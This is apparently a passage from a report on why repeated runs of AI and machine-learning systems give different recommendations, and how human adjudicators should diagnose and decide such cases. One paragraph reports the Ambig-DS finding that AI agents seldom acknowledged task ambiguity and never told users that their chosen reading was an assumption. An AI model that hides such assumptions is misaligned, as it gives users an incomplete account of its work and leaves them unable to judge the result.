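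How developers prepare the data can matter as much as chance in training. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) studied records with missing values, which developers usually fill in with estimates before training. In a dataset for predicting people's incomes, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on how the missing values were filled in. The researchers designed some of these methods to make conflicts rarer or more common, so ordinary choices may have a smaller effect. A team can test for this effect by filling in the missing values in two reasonable ways and retraining. If a person's result changes, it may depend on how those values were filled in.

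A small number of conflicts does not prove that the data are good, however. Ganesh and colleagues compared versions of a dataset and applied the same standard for a good model to each. When a version made the two outcomes harder to tell apart, fewer models met the standard, and those that did tended to conflict less.

### A study of 127 optimisation problems

The largest test of how far better settings can reduce disagreement comes from software engineering. In *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026) examined 127 problems, such as choosing the settings of a database or planning a software project. Measuring how well an option works may require running the whole system, so EZR, the optimiser they tested, measures only a few options. It uses them to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts how good the others are.

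The researchers ran EZR 20 times on each problem with different seeds, then tested each problem's 20 trees on the same 100 cases, for a total of 12,700 cases across all problems. They counted the trees as agreeing on a case if the standard deviation of the 20 predictions was less than 0.35 times that of the true values across the dataset.

| Result | Default settings | Better settings |
|---|---|---|
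| Test cases on which the 20 runs agreed | 364 (2.9%) | 1,740 (13.7%) |
| Average spread of errors in the outcomes | 17.4 | 13.6 |
| Problems on which the quality of recommendations ranked top | 74 of 127 | 119 of 127 |

The better settings included four changes. EZR measured 50 options instead of 20, and it chose options close to the best ones it had already found. The trees stopped dividing the data slightly earlier, and they chose each question with a formula less sensitive to small changes in how often rare outcomes occur. Changing how EZR chose options had an especially large effect on consistency and required no extra measurements. Together, the four changes produced steadier results and better recommendations.

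The 2.9% figure measures how often all 20 predictions were close together, not how often the runs gave the same recommendation. EZR measures the ten options with the best predictions and recommends the best of them, so runs with different predictions can still recommend equally good options. The figure also depends on the cut-off. At the loosest cut-off, 1.0 instead of 0.35, agreement was 31.7% with the default settings and 65.8% with the better ones.

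Rayegan and colleagues distinguish *structural instability*, where runs produce models of different form, from *performance instability*, where the outcomes of the models' recommendations differ. They measured structural instability by comparing which features the trees used, giving more weight to features near the top. The better settings made predictions much more consistent but left the trees about as varied as before. For example, the tree from one run might split first on a project's deadline and the tree from another on the team's experience, yet both might lead to equally good choices.

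This matters for diagnosis because a difference in form may not need fixing. It also means that the features in a single tree poorly explain why an option is good, since another run may use different ones. Similarly, the clinic plans A, B, D and A, B, E are different, but their expected outcomes are almost the same.

Much of the disagreement remained even with the better settings. Removing features whose apparent influence could be explained by another feature raised agreement from 1,740 cases to 2,390, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also replaced the trees with methods that group similar options. These were more consistent, but even the best reached agreement on fewer than 51% of cases.

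Rayegan and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the data. The data were noisy and included few measured options, and many models fitted them almost equally well. They describe the result as evidence rather than proof, which seems right because three grouping methods cannot represent every possible learner and a team with more money could measure more options. To show that the data limit agreement, researchers would have to improve the data and see whether agreement rises.

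### Ambiguous questions and questions of value

Runs may disagree because the request is ambiguous, in which case more data will not help. "Choose the best three sites" could mean the sites with the shortest average journey or the sites that leave the fewest people with a very long one. If the request does not specify which, the system may interpret it differently from one run to the next.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six language models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. The models could use simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email search, which always returned the same result for the same request. Some tasks were deliberately vague, for example "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The details the models gave the tools were less consistent between runs for vague tasks, scoring 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for clear ones.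 Only four tasks were vague, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A model's output seldom includes a warning that the task is ambiguous. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave AI agents data-science tasks with an ambiguous objective. For every model, fewer than 10% of the logs contained an acknowledgment of the ambiguity, and none of the final answers included a note that the chosen reading was an assumption the user could change. Someone who reads only the answers will probably miss the ambiguity, so the staff should compare the assumptions behind different runs.

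An evaluator can test whether the wording is responsible by writing out each reading and running it several times. If ten runs agree on A, B and D when the aim is the shortest average journey, and ten agree on A, B and E when the aim is to avoid very long journeys, the wording caused the split. If runs of the same reading still disagree, there is another cause.

Clarifying the wording can reveal that the answer depends on a value judgment. Suppose the agency cares about both average journeys and very long ones. The staff then have to give each a weight in the formula, and they can't determine the right weights from the data. They can try several weights that the people affected might reasonably defend. If D ranks first under some weights and E under others, someone has to decide which goal matters more.

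It can be hard to tell an ambiguous question from one with too little data. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) separates them in a manual review of 100 cases in which at least two AI approaches disagreed with the reference answer. The reviewers had four possible diagnoses: the reference was wrong, the approaches were wrong, the task allowed more than one answer, or there was too little information. A useful test is whether two careful people could still defend different answers if they had all the missing facts. If so, the task needs clarifying.

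### Finding where language-model runs part

A language model's recommendation often has no score, which rules out the rescoring test. But many systems search for documents or use other software before answering, and comparing their logs can show where two runs diverged.

Gupta, Bhatia and Li traced these paths in a working system that answers questions about a company's products (*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, 2026). They ran 739 questions ten times each, with the same model, tools, documents and settings. The system found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

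Their method compares runs in pairs:

1. Record each run as an ordered list of steps, including the document collections it opened, its searches, its reasoning and its answer.
2. Ask a language model whether the two answers mean the same thing, and set the pair aside if they do.
3. For the remaining pairs, line up the two lists and find the first step at which the runs acted differently.
4. Count how often each kind of step comes first.

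To compare searches, the researchers first check whether both runs made the same number of them. If so, they pair the searches across the runs by similarity of wording and look at the least similar pair. If that pair's similarity is below a fixed level, they count the searches as different.

Ten runs give 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 pairs in all. The answers differed in 8,092 of them, about 24%.

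| First difference between the runs | Share of the 8,092 pairs |
|---|---|
| Tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Searches | 43.9% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| One run took extra steps | 12.2% |
| Same path, different answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

Nearly half of the differences in searches came from runs making different numbers of searches in the first round. For instance, when a user asked about administration and usage reports, one run made four searches and another made three.

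The point where the runs diverge suggests what to test next. If the runs open documents for different products, the question may not make clear which product the user means. If they search differently, the team can give both runs the same documents and let them continue. If their answers then agree, the different searches probably caused the disagreement.

Sometimes two runs follow the same path and still contradict each other. Gupta and colleagues found 185 such pairs. In one, the first run's answer was that a certain kind of test environment could not be reset, while the second's was that it could, with caution. In such cases, the team should read the documents to see whether they settle the point.

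The first difference between two runs is not always the cause of their disagreement, since runs can make different numbers of searches and still reach the same answer. Gupta and colleagues excluded pairs whose answers matched, so their table does not show how often those pairs differed in the same ways. If matching pairs differed in their number of searches just as often, that difference would explain little. The shares in the table also depend on the similarity levels the researchers chose, which they did not vary. They have not yet tested whether fixing the search plan makes answers more consistent.

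Comparing what the runs did is better than comparing their exact words. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that pairs of runs began to differ in wording within the first 1% of their logs, even at temperature zero. A word-by-word comparison would therefore place almost every split near the beginning, including splits that made no difference.

Yagubyan's results suggest that a missing or extra step is worth investigating before a rephrased search. When a model used nearly the same tools in the same order each time, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the tools or their order varied more. Differences in the details given to the tools, such as the wording of a search, had no clear link to success.

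Early disagreement between runs is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), one Llama model's runs had diverged by the second step in 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. But for all four models tested, agreement at that step predicted errors in the majority answer little better than chance. Agreement on the final answer was a better predictor.

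## How agreement and disagreement sway the person who decides

In the studies compared earlier, agreement multiplied the odds of a correct recommendation by only 1.2 to 1.8. An adjudicator who sees ten matching recommendations may give them far more weight than that increase warrants. Several experiments have tested how people respond when AI recommendations agree or disagree. Most used different models, or different parts of one system, so their results apply only partly to repeated runs.

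### Deference to a single recommendation

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a recommendation because an automated system produced it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience.

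People can make the mistake of following wrong advice, which researchers call *over-reliance*, or of rejecting right advice, which they call *under-reliance*. A display that makes people follow the AI more often, whether or not it is right, will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. Researchers have to measure both to find out whether a display helps people tell good advice from bad.

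### Ten answers from one model

In the experiment closest to a repeated-run check, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a question to answer with help from GPT-4. Each person saw a single answer, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted. The researchers asked them to imagine they had put the same question to the model ten separate times.

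Questionnaires on trust and workload showed no statistically significant differences, but with 19 participants only a large effect would have been detectable. In interviews, one participant thought the model was reliable because its ten answers were similar. Another said frequent disagreement would reduce their trust, but also thought varied answers showed how much the model knew, so people do not always see variation as a warning.

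One of the questions shows the danger of counting answers without reading them. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa is the youngest in hers and also has a brother. Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers in one set began by naming Keira. Two of those eight then contradicted themselves and arrived at Clarissa. Someone who counted only first sentences would favour the wrong answer by eight to two and miss the contradictions.

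### Panels of three and five advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 348 people in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They gave a first answer, saw each AI adviser's advice with a short explanation, and then gave a final answer.

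The advisers were decision trees from one random forest, and each was right in 35 of the 50 cases. Trees in a forest differ because of random choices in training, so these panels resemble a predictive model retrained with several random seeds. But the participants saw the trees as separate advisers.

The researchers varied the panel size for 260 of the participants. In two of the tasks, participants gave better final answers with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. Panel size made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

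Agreement within the panel had a stronger effect. The table covers three-adviser panels and cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Kept own answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Two to one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Two to one | 31% | 75% |
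| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Two to one | 37% | 65% |

Unanimity made people more willing to give up their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. One participant explained that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Tsuchiya and Baba call this over-reliance, rightly so for the cases where the panel was wrong, but unanimity didn't make decisions worse overall. When participants had first disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 47% to 51% if it was split. Unanimous panels were more accurate in this experiment, so it made some sense to trust them more.

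In panels of five, a single dissenting adviser weakened the pull of the majority.

| Share who switched to the majority's answer | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four to one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three to two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

The drop from unanimity to one dissent was significant for reoffending and dating. It is less clear that a dissent helps people catch mistakes, because the share who kept a right answer against a wrong majority did not change significantly in any task. For reoffending, one dissent made final answers less accurate among people who had first disagreed with the majority. They were right 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous, compared with 37% when it split four to one.

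When the panel split three to two, the advice did not improve accuracy in any task, and people became less confident in two of the three. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. Some participants wrote that disagreement had confused them, but ratings of confusion did not differ significantly between panel sizes. Another possible reason is that such a narrow majority is weak evidence of the right answer, so people had little to gain from the advice.

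The other 88 participants saw three advisers with human names, photographs and a conversational style. This presentation had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the advice.

### When agreement carries no information

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had some reason to trust a unanimous panel, but those in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) lacked that reason. The study asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications, and once from both together. Half of the participants saw only the combined assessment, which served as the AI's overall advice, and the other half also saw the two separate assessments.

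The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, both when the two separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right.

| Separate assessments | Followed right advice: hidden | Shown | Overrode wrong advice: hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

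Seeing the agreement made people follow the advice more often, whether the advice was right or wrong, but disagreement had almost no effect. The exact figures for wrong advice are uncertain because each row includes only eight cars.

Visible agreement still raised the share of correct decisions by 3.8 percentage points, because the advice was usually right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, people gained 9.2 × *a* points from following right advice more often and lost 12.5 × (1 − *a*) points from overriding wrong advice less often. The gain and loss are equal when *a* is about 58%, so with a less accurate AI and the same changes in behaviour, visible agreement would have made decisions worse.

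The participants would have done better by always following the advice, which was correct 75% of the time. They were right 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what they saw. About two thirds of their overrides replaced correct advice with a wrong decision. Adding written explanations made people more accurate, but again mainly by making them follow correct advice more often. The explanations did not help them spot wrong advice.

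These three assessments were parts of one system and each used different information, so they were not repeated runs. Photographs and specifications can reveal different problems with a car, but repeated runs have identical inputs, so there is even less reason to treat their agreement as independent confirmation. People will probably still take agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy without knowing whether it is one. The participants' lack of response to disagreement is less likely to carry over, because they also saw overall advice that had already settled the conflict, and divided runs come with no such advice unless the team adds it.

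### A second opinion that disagrees

In an earlier set of experiments, disagreement had the stronger effect. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw a second opinion from another person, which matched the AI's advice 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

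A second opinion that disagreed with the AI cut the odds of people following the AI by 61% to 70% when the AI was right, and by 62% to 75% when it was wrong, compared with no second opinion. People became more sceptical of the AI but no better at telling when it had made a mistake. Over-reliance fell, under-reliance rose, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. People who saw a second opinion that agreed with the AI did not follow the AI more than people who saw no second opinion, and they followed it less often when it was wrong.

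A further experiment with 516 people varied the stated source of the second opinion. Participants responded in much the same way whether they believed it came from a person or from another AI model.

The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds, so most participants can't have read the reviews in full. An adjudicator who studies a case closely may depend less on the advice than they did.

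In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Among everyone who had this option, over-reliance still fell and under-reliance still rose. For those who asked at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, disagreement made people follow the AI less, but agreement never made them follow it more. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, visible agreement made people follow the AI more, while visible disagreement had almost no effect. The tasks and displays differed too much to tell why the results differed. The extra information did not clearly help people separate right advice from wrong in either experiment.

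### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

If people are poor at judging AI advice, an organisation can ask them to judge the case instead. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, the organisation accepts their decision. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

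The researchers simulated this procedure using ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data.

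The gain came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the advice | Tie-breaker who did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: sided with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: sided against the AI | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own first answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so they lost more than they gained. Separate judgement, by contrast, was weak when the AI was wrong, doing about 12 points worse than the usual arrangement.

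The procedure amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI, with the second person voting only when needed. Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The result is right with probability

*ha* + *h*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 − *h*)

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and both people are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong, and the AI and the tie-breaker are right. For *h* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, the total is 82.6%. A person who responded to advice at the rates in the table would be right 75.4% of the time. The measured gain was smaller than this, partly because people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult.

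The tie-breaker also adds work, and is needed in about a fifth to a half of cases. Some of the improvement may come simply from consulting a second person, since the usual arrangement used only one. The procedure depends on people who can do the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all from a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time.

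A team could use the most common recommendation from its runs as the AI's vote. That recommendation should count as one vote however many runs there were, because runs of the same system share many errors. The method suits decisions with two options. When there are 56 possible sets of three clinics, a person and the planner would seldom choose exactly the same set, even if they agreed on most of what matters.

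### Professionals and online participants

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers making short, unfamiliar decisions with little at stake. Professionals know more about their cases, which may help them catch errors. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and professional appraisers, but participants who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often.

Expertise does not fully protect people from being swayed, as the radiologists' results show. EDPS also describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations made their choices less accurate. However, Berger and colleagues used data that included dermatologists and experienced colonoscopy specialists, and separate judgement outperformed AI advice in those groups too.

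Professionals also work under pressures that an online experiment leaves out. When Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers, some local managers discouraged or prohibited advisers from overriding it. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. That figure does not show whether they deferred too much, because it does not separate right recommendations from wrong ones. If staff expect trouble for overriding a system, changing how it displays its recommendations will probably have little effect.

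### How to present the runs

The adjudicator should record a view of the case before seeing any recommendation. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent decisions, as a way to detect automation bias. It gives others an independent judgement to compare with the final decision, and the procedure that Berger and colleagues tested requires it. The evidence that it improves the adjudicator's own decision is weaker. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment answered before seeing the panel's answers, yet many still abandoned right answers when a unanimous panel was wrong. People may also become too reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it.

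The display should describe the runs as one system run several times, never as several advisers. The main reason is accuracy, since ten runs are not ten independent opinions. It is doubtful that this wording changes behaviour. The stated source of a second opinion made little difference in Lu and colleagues' experiment, and Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people treated dependent sources as independent confirmation even after a warning. Some evidence suggests that descriptions do matter. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), when a language model's responses were inconsistent, people's answers matched the model's 62% of the time, compared with 57% among people who had first watched a video presenting such models as machines.

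An adjudicator who sees only a count such as "10 out of 10" has to guess how likely the recommendation is to be right. A team with calibration cases should instead show the measured accuracy at that level of agreement. For the hardship grants, the display could state that unanimous recommendations were right in 209 of 220 past cases. Mishra and colleagues propose linking disagreement to a signal of reliability, and cite studies in which estimates of correctness or uncertainty helped people judge advice. None of the experiments above tested this display, so a team should try it with its own staff. If nobody has measured the accuracy, the display should state that.

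Finally, the adjudicator needs to see how the recommendations differ. Ten full explanations take a long time to read and mostly repeat one another, so it is better to group matching runs and describe the differences between the groups. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest something similar, as do Mishra and colleagues, but neither group tested it. However, Mishra and colleagues cite one study in which adding each model's reasons to a notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance. The safest differences to show are ones the adjudicator can check, such as a score, a missing fact or a different assumption.

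For the clinics, the whole display could fit in a few lines:

> The planner ran ten times on the same data. Nine runs chose sites A and B. Seven of these added D and two added E. The two plans' scores differ by 0.3 points, less than the uncertainty of 2 points. The remaining run chose C, F and G, which scored 9 points lower than A, B and D. Nobody has measured how often the planner is right at this level of agreement.

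## Deciding when the recommendations diverge

The clinic display gives the adjudicator three plans, one of which is doubtful. The next step depends on why the runs produced different plans. For example, more computing time can complete an unfinished search, but it can't clarify what the agency meant by "the best sites".

### A response for each cause

| Cause of the disagreement | Response | If that doesn't settle it |
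|---|---|---|
| A faulty run | Discard it and repeat it under the intended conditions | Repeat the whole set, if the fault may have affected other runs |
| An unfinished search | Continue the weaker searches and take the best valid score | Use the best plan so far, if it beats what staff would choose unaided |
| A near-tie | Choose on grounds that the score left out | Choose either, and record that the choice was free |
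| Thin data | Collect the facts that could change the decision | Choose an option that does well under every plausible value |
| An ambiguous question, or one of values | Return it to whoever set it | Have the responsible person choose a reading or goal openly |

A run that replaces a failed one should normally use the same seed. If a run crashed, rerunning it with a new seed would also give the team a new random draw, and so another chance of a different recommendation. If a setting caused the failure, such as a length limit that cut off one answer, the team should change that setting for every run.

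Near-ties should be decided on grounds that the score didn't include. If journey times already count in the score, using them again to break the tie gives them double weight. It is also safer to list the grounds before anyone knows which option they favour.

New data are worth collecting only if they could change the decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a survey would lead the agency to a different site, and that the better site would then save £100,000. It is worth spending at most 20% of £100,000, or £20,000, on the survey, including the cost of the delay. If no survey is possible, the agency can look for a plan that does well whether the population grows slowly or quickly. For example, one plan might score 100 with slow growth and 70 with fast growth, while another scores 92 and 90. Choosing the second plan would sacrifice at most eight points, compared with a possible 20 for the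 first.

When a question is ambiguous, the adjudicator should show the person who set it the possible readings and what the system recommends under each, rather than quietly picking a reading. This can take very little time. In the financial-advice study by Bakshi and colleagues, one clarifying question cut the average swing in the advice from 33.5 percentage points to 1.9.

If none of these responses works, or nobody can find the cause, the adjudicator should postpone the decision or make it without the system, using whatever method the organisation would have used before. The adjudicator shouldn't settle the matter by counting how many runs favoured each recommendation, because nobody knows what that count measures.

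### When a majority vote is defensible

Taking the most common recommendation is quick and looks impartial. It is a reasonable rule for repeated judgements that have a right answer but no score, such as sorting letters by topic, if mistakes are easy to correct and calibration cases show that the vote is right more often than a single run. The team has to decide in advance how to treat ties.

Even then, the result of the vote depends partly on chance. Banerjee and colleagues point out that cost often keeps groups of models small, and that two small groups trained in the same way can reach different decisions about a borderline case.

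A vote is the wrong method when a trustworthy score exists, since the best plan may come from a single run. It is also wrong for ambiguous questions, because it selects the most common reading, which may not be the intended one. Voting also cannot settle a question of values. The clinics' locations do not affect the runs, so a majority of runs gives no public authority to the goal behind its recommendation.

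Votes can also produce contradictory results when a decision has several parts. Suppose a hardship grant requires both low savings and an urgent need. In four runs, the system finds that an applicant meets both conditions. In three it finds only low savings, and in the other three only an urgent need. If the runs are counted by their final recommendation, the grant is refused by six to four. But if they are counted on each condition separately, both conditions are met by seven to three, so the applicant qualifies. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. More runs won't resolve it, so the adjudicator has to look at the evidence on savings and need.

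A simple majority also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a test. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the condition, *M* the loss from missing it, and *F* the loss from an unnecessary test. Testing has the lower expected loss when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*M* + *F*). If missing the condition is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the doctor should test whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. Now suppose three of ten runs suggest the condition, and 20% of past patients with that result had it. The doctor should order the test, although seven runs advised against it.

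### Urgency, reversibility and the default

Staff must sometimes decide before they can find out why the runs gave different recommendations. The organisation therefore needs a *default*, the action staff will take in those cases. It should choose the default before the runs start, while nobody knows whom it will help.

Doing nothing is not always the safest default. If a local authority refuses a hardship grant while staff investigate, the applicant may lose their home. Small emergency payments would be a better default, because the authority can stop them later but may be unable to undo an eviction.

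The same reasoning applies to decisions with more time. If a decision is easy to reverse, the adjudicator can act on fairly weak evidence and watch the results. If it is hard to reverse and waiting would do little harm, postponing makes sense. The most difficult decisions are both urgent and irreversible, and for these the adjudicator should compare the worst plausible result of each option as well as the average. Splitting the decision often helps. For example, an agency that is unsure of a site could take a short lease or open a temporary clinic first.

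### Settling the clinics

The health agency can split its decision too. Suppose staff continued the run that produced C, F and G, using the same seed, and the result changed to A, B and D. That would mean the original search had stopped too early, so the agency could drop C, F and G.

The other nine runs all included A and B. Before starting on those two clinics, the staff need to check that the pair is good with either D or E, which it is, because the two complete plans are nearly tied. They should also check whether the choice of third site affects the first two buildings. If D is close to A, for example, clinic A may need fewer consulting rooms with D than with E. Finally, A and B should be able to cope for a while without a third clinic, in case it opens late.

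With those checks done, the agency can build A and B and choose the third site based on local considerations. Suppose the planner's score covered driving times and building costs, but not bus routes, lease terms or residents' views. Staff find that E is beside a bus station and that its owner will let the agency leave after three years. D has neither advantage, and residents have no strong preference, so the agency chooses E.

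Only two of the ten runs included E, but that is no objection when the plans are nearly tied.

### When a seed settles someone's outcome

A near-tie between two clinic sites does little harm. But if a lender's model is equally likely to approve or refuse an applicant depending on its random seed, chance decides whether the applicant gets the loan, and nobody has disclosed this.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision of this kind does not usually wrong the applicant. In their view, the complaint is essentially that the lender chose a poor way to find good borrowers. A lender has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently. The decision may still be wrong for other reasons, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise about the criteria.

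Creel and Hellman think the serious problem begins when many lenders or employers use the same system. An applicant whom one employer rejects for an arbitrary reason can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, they will all reject that applicant. Creel and Hellman therefore want to keep the same people from being rejected everywhere, rather than remove every arbitrary feature. One method is to keep several equally good models and pick one at random for each decision, so that the errors fall on different people.

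The main objection is that some organisations owe people more than a private lender does. Lockfisch and colleagues accept that arbitrariness may be harmless elsewhere, but argue that patients have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment and to informed consent. Patients cannot easily give meaningful consent to a diagnosis that depends on which of several equally good networks the hospital installed. A similar argument applies to public authorities, which usually have to treat like cases alike. If these bodies picked a model at random, they would spread the unfairness without removing it.

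#### Resolving doubt in the person's favour

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) suggest another approach for decisions that could punish someone. They studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will return to prison for a new crime. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups.

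All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people in the test, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Most disputed cases were close to the line between the two predictions. For these, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score any model gives. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the accused. The person would otherwise have to show that an equally valid model gives a lower score, which is nearly impossible without access to the models.

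| Result for 1,881 people released in 2019 | Single scoring model (average of ten) | Lowest score from 78 models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Wrongly predicted to reoffend, among those who did not | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Missed, among those who did reoffend | 17.0% | 31.1% |

About 29% of the people in the test reoffended. The rule would therefore have spared about 200 people a wrong prediction of reoffending, but missed about 77 more who did reoffend. The main objection is this added risk to public safety, which Singh and Castillo acknowledge. Whether the trade-off is fair depends on how harmful the new crimes are and how a high score affects a prisoner. Even the lenient rule would have missed far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi, the system in use, which missed 84.3% of them.

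The gain in accuracy may not carry over to other systems. Most people do not reoffend, so a rule that moves doubtful cases towards "will not reoffend" will often be right. The training data also lacked recently released people who had stayed out of prison, which probably made the models predict reoffending too often. Adding a model can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it, so an agency that adopts the rule has to fix the set of models in advance. Otherwise, it could make almost anyone look safe by adding more models.

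#### Declining to answer

In medicine, there may be no safe prediction, because a false alarm can lead to needless surgery and a missed disease can kill. Lockfisch and colleagues therefore recommend that their panels of networks abstain unless all members agree.

Abstention greatly reduces the influence of any one seed, but a second panel may still reach a different answer even when the first is unanimous. On abdominal scans, two single networks of one design gave the same answer for 95.9% of images, and two panels of ten gave the same answer for 97.5% of the images that both classified. On breast ultrasound, however, agreement for the same design fell from 90.0% with single networks to 87.9% with panels. The ultrasound test contained only 156 images, so the fall may be due to chance.

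The main objection to leaving these images to a doctor is that they are often the hardest to read, and people are inconsistent too. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites research showing that judges disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own past decisions on similar ones. Sending a case to a doctor helps if the doctor can examine the patient or order another test, but much less if the doctor only looks at the same image.

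#### Drawing lots

Resolving every doubt in the applicant's favour is impossible when there are more deserving applicants than places. Jain and colleagues propose a lottery for scarce goods such as organs, jobs and training places. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a *claim*, a person's fair entitlement to be considered for a good because of need, merit or desert. Suppose one kidney is available for two patients, whose chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. Always giving it to the first patient ignores the second's claim, which is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both patients a chance of getting the kidney.

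Their version for predictive models works in three steps:

1. Retrain the model several times on random parts of the data, and have each version list the people it would select.
2. Give a place to everyone whom all the versions select.
3. Draw the remaining places one at a time, with each remaining person's chance proportional to the number of versions that selected them.

A person selected by ten of 11 versions is therefore ten times as likely to win a given draw as someone selected by only one, and someone selected by none has no chance.

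Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss unemployment records, with enough places for a quarter of the people. The places were meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. With one type of model, a lottery assigned 32% of the places, and the share of places that reached the intended people fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a less stable type, the lottery assigned 74% of the places and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. The drops were small because the models were not accurate enough for their exact rankings to matter much.

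Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objects that a weighted lottery can give a terrible result when the claims are very unequal, such as giving the kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival over one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues respond by using the lottery only for claims near the cut-off and leaving out very strong and very weak ones. This answers the extreme cases, but someone still has to decide how strong or weak a claim must be to be left out.

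The public may also object to a lottery, since Singh and Castillo cite research in which people often disliked random decisions. A lottery of this kind is at least better than a hidden seed, because applicants can know that a draw took place and what their chances were. Jain and colleagues don't recommend lotteries for criminal justice. Defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals, and a court has to judge each one separately.

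### Third readers of mammograms

Breast screening programmes have long resolved disagreements about identical inputs. In the UK, two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a small group decides. Some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall.

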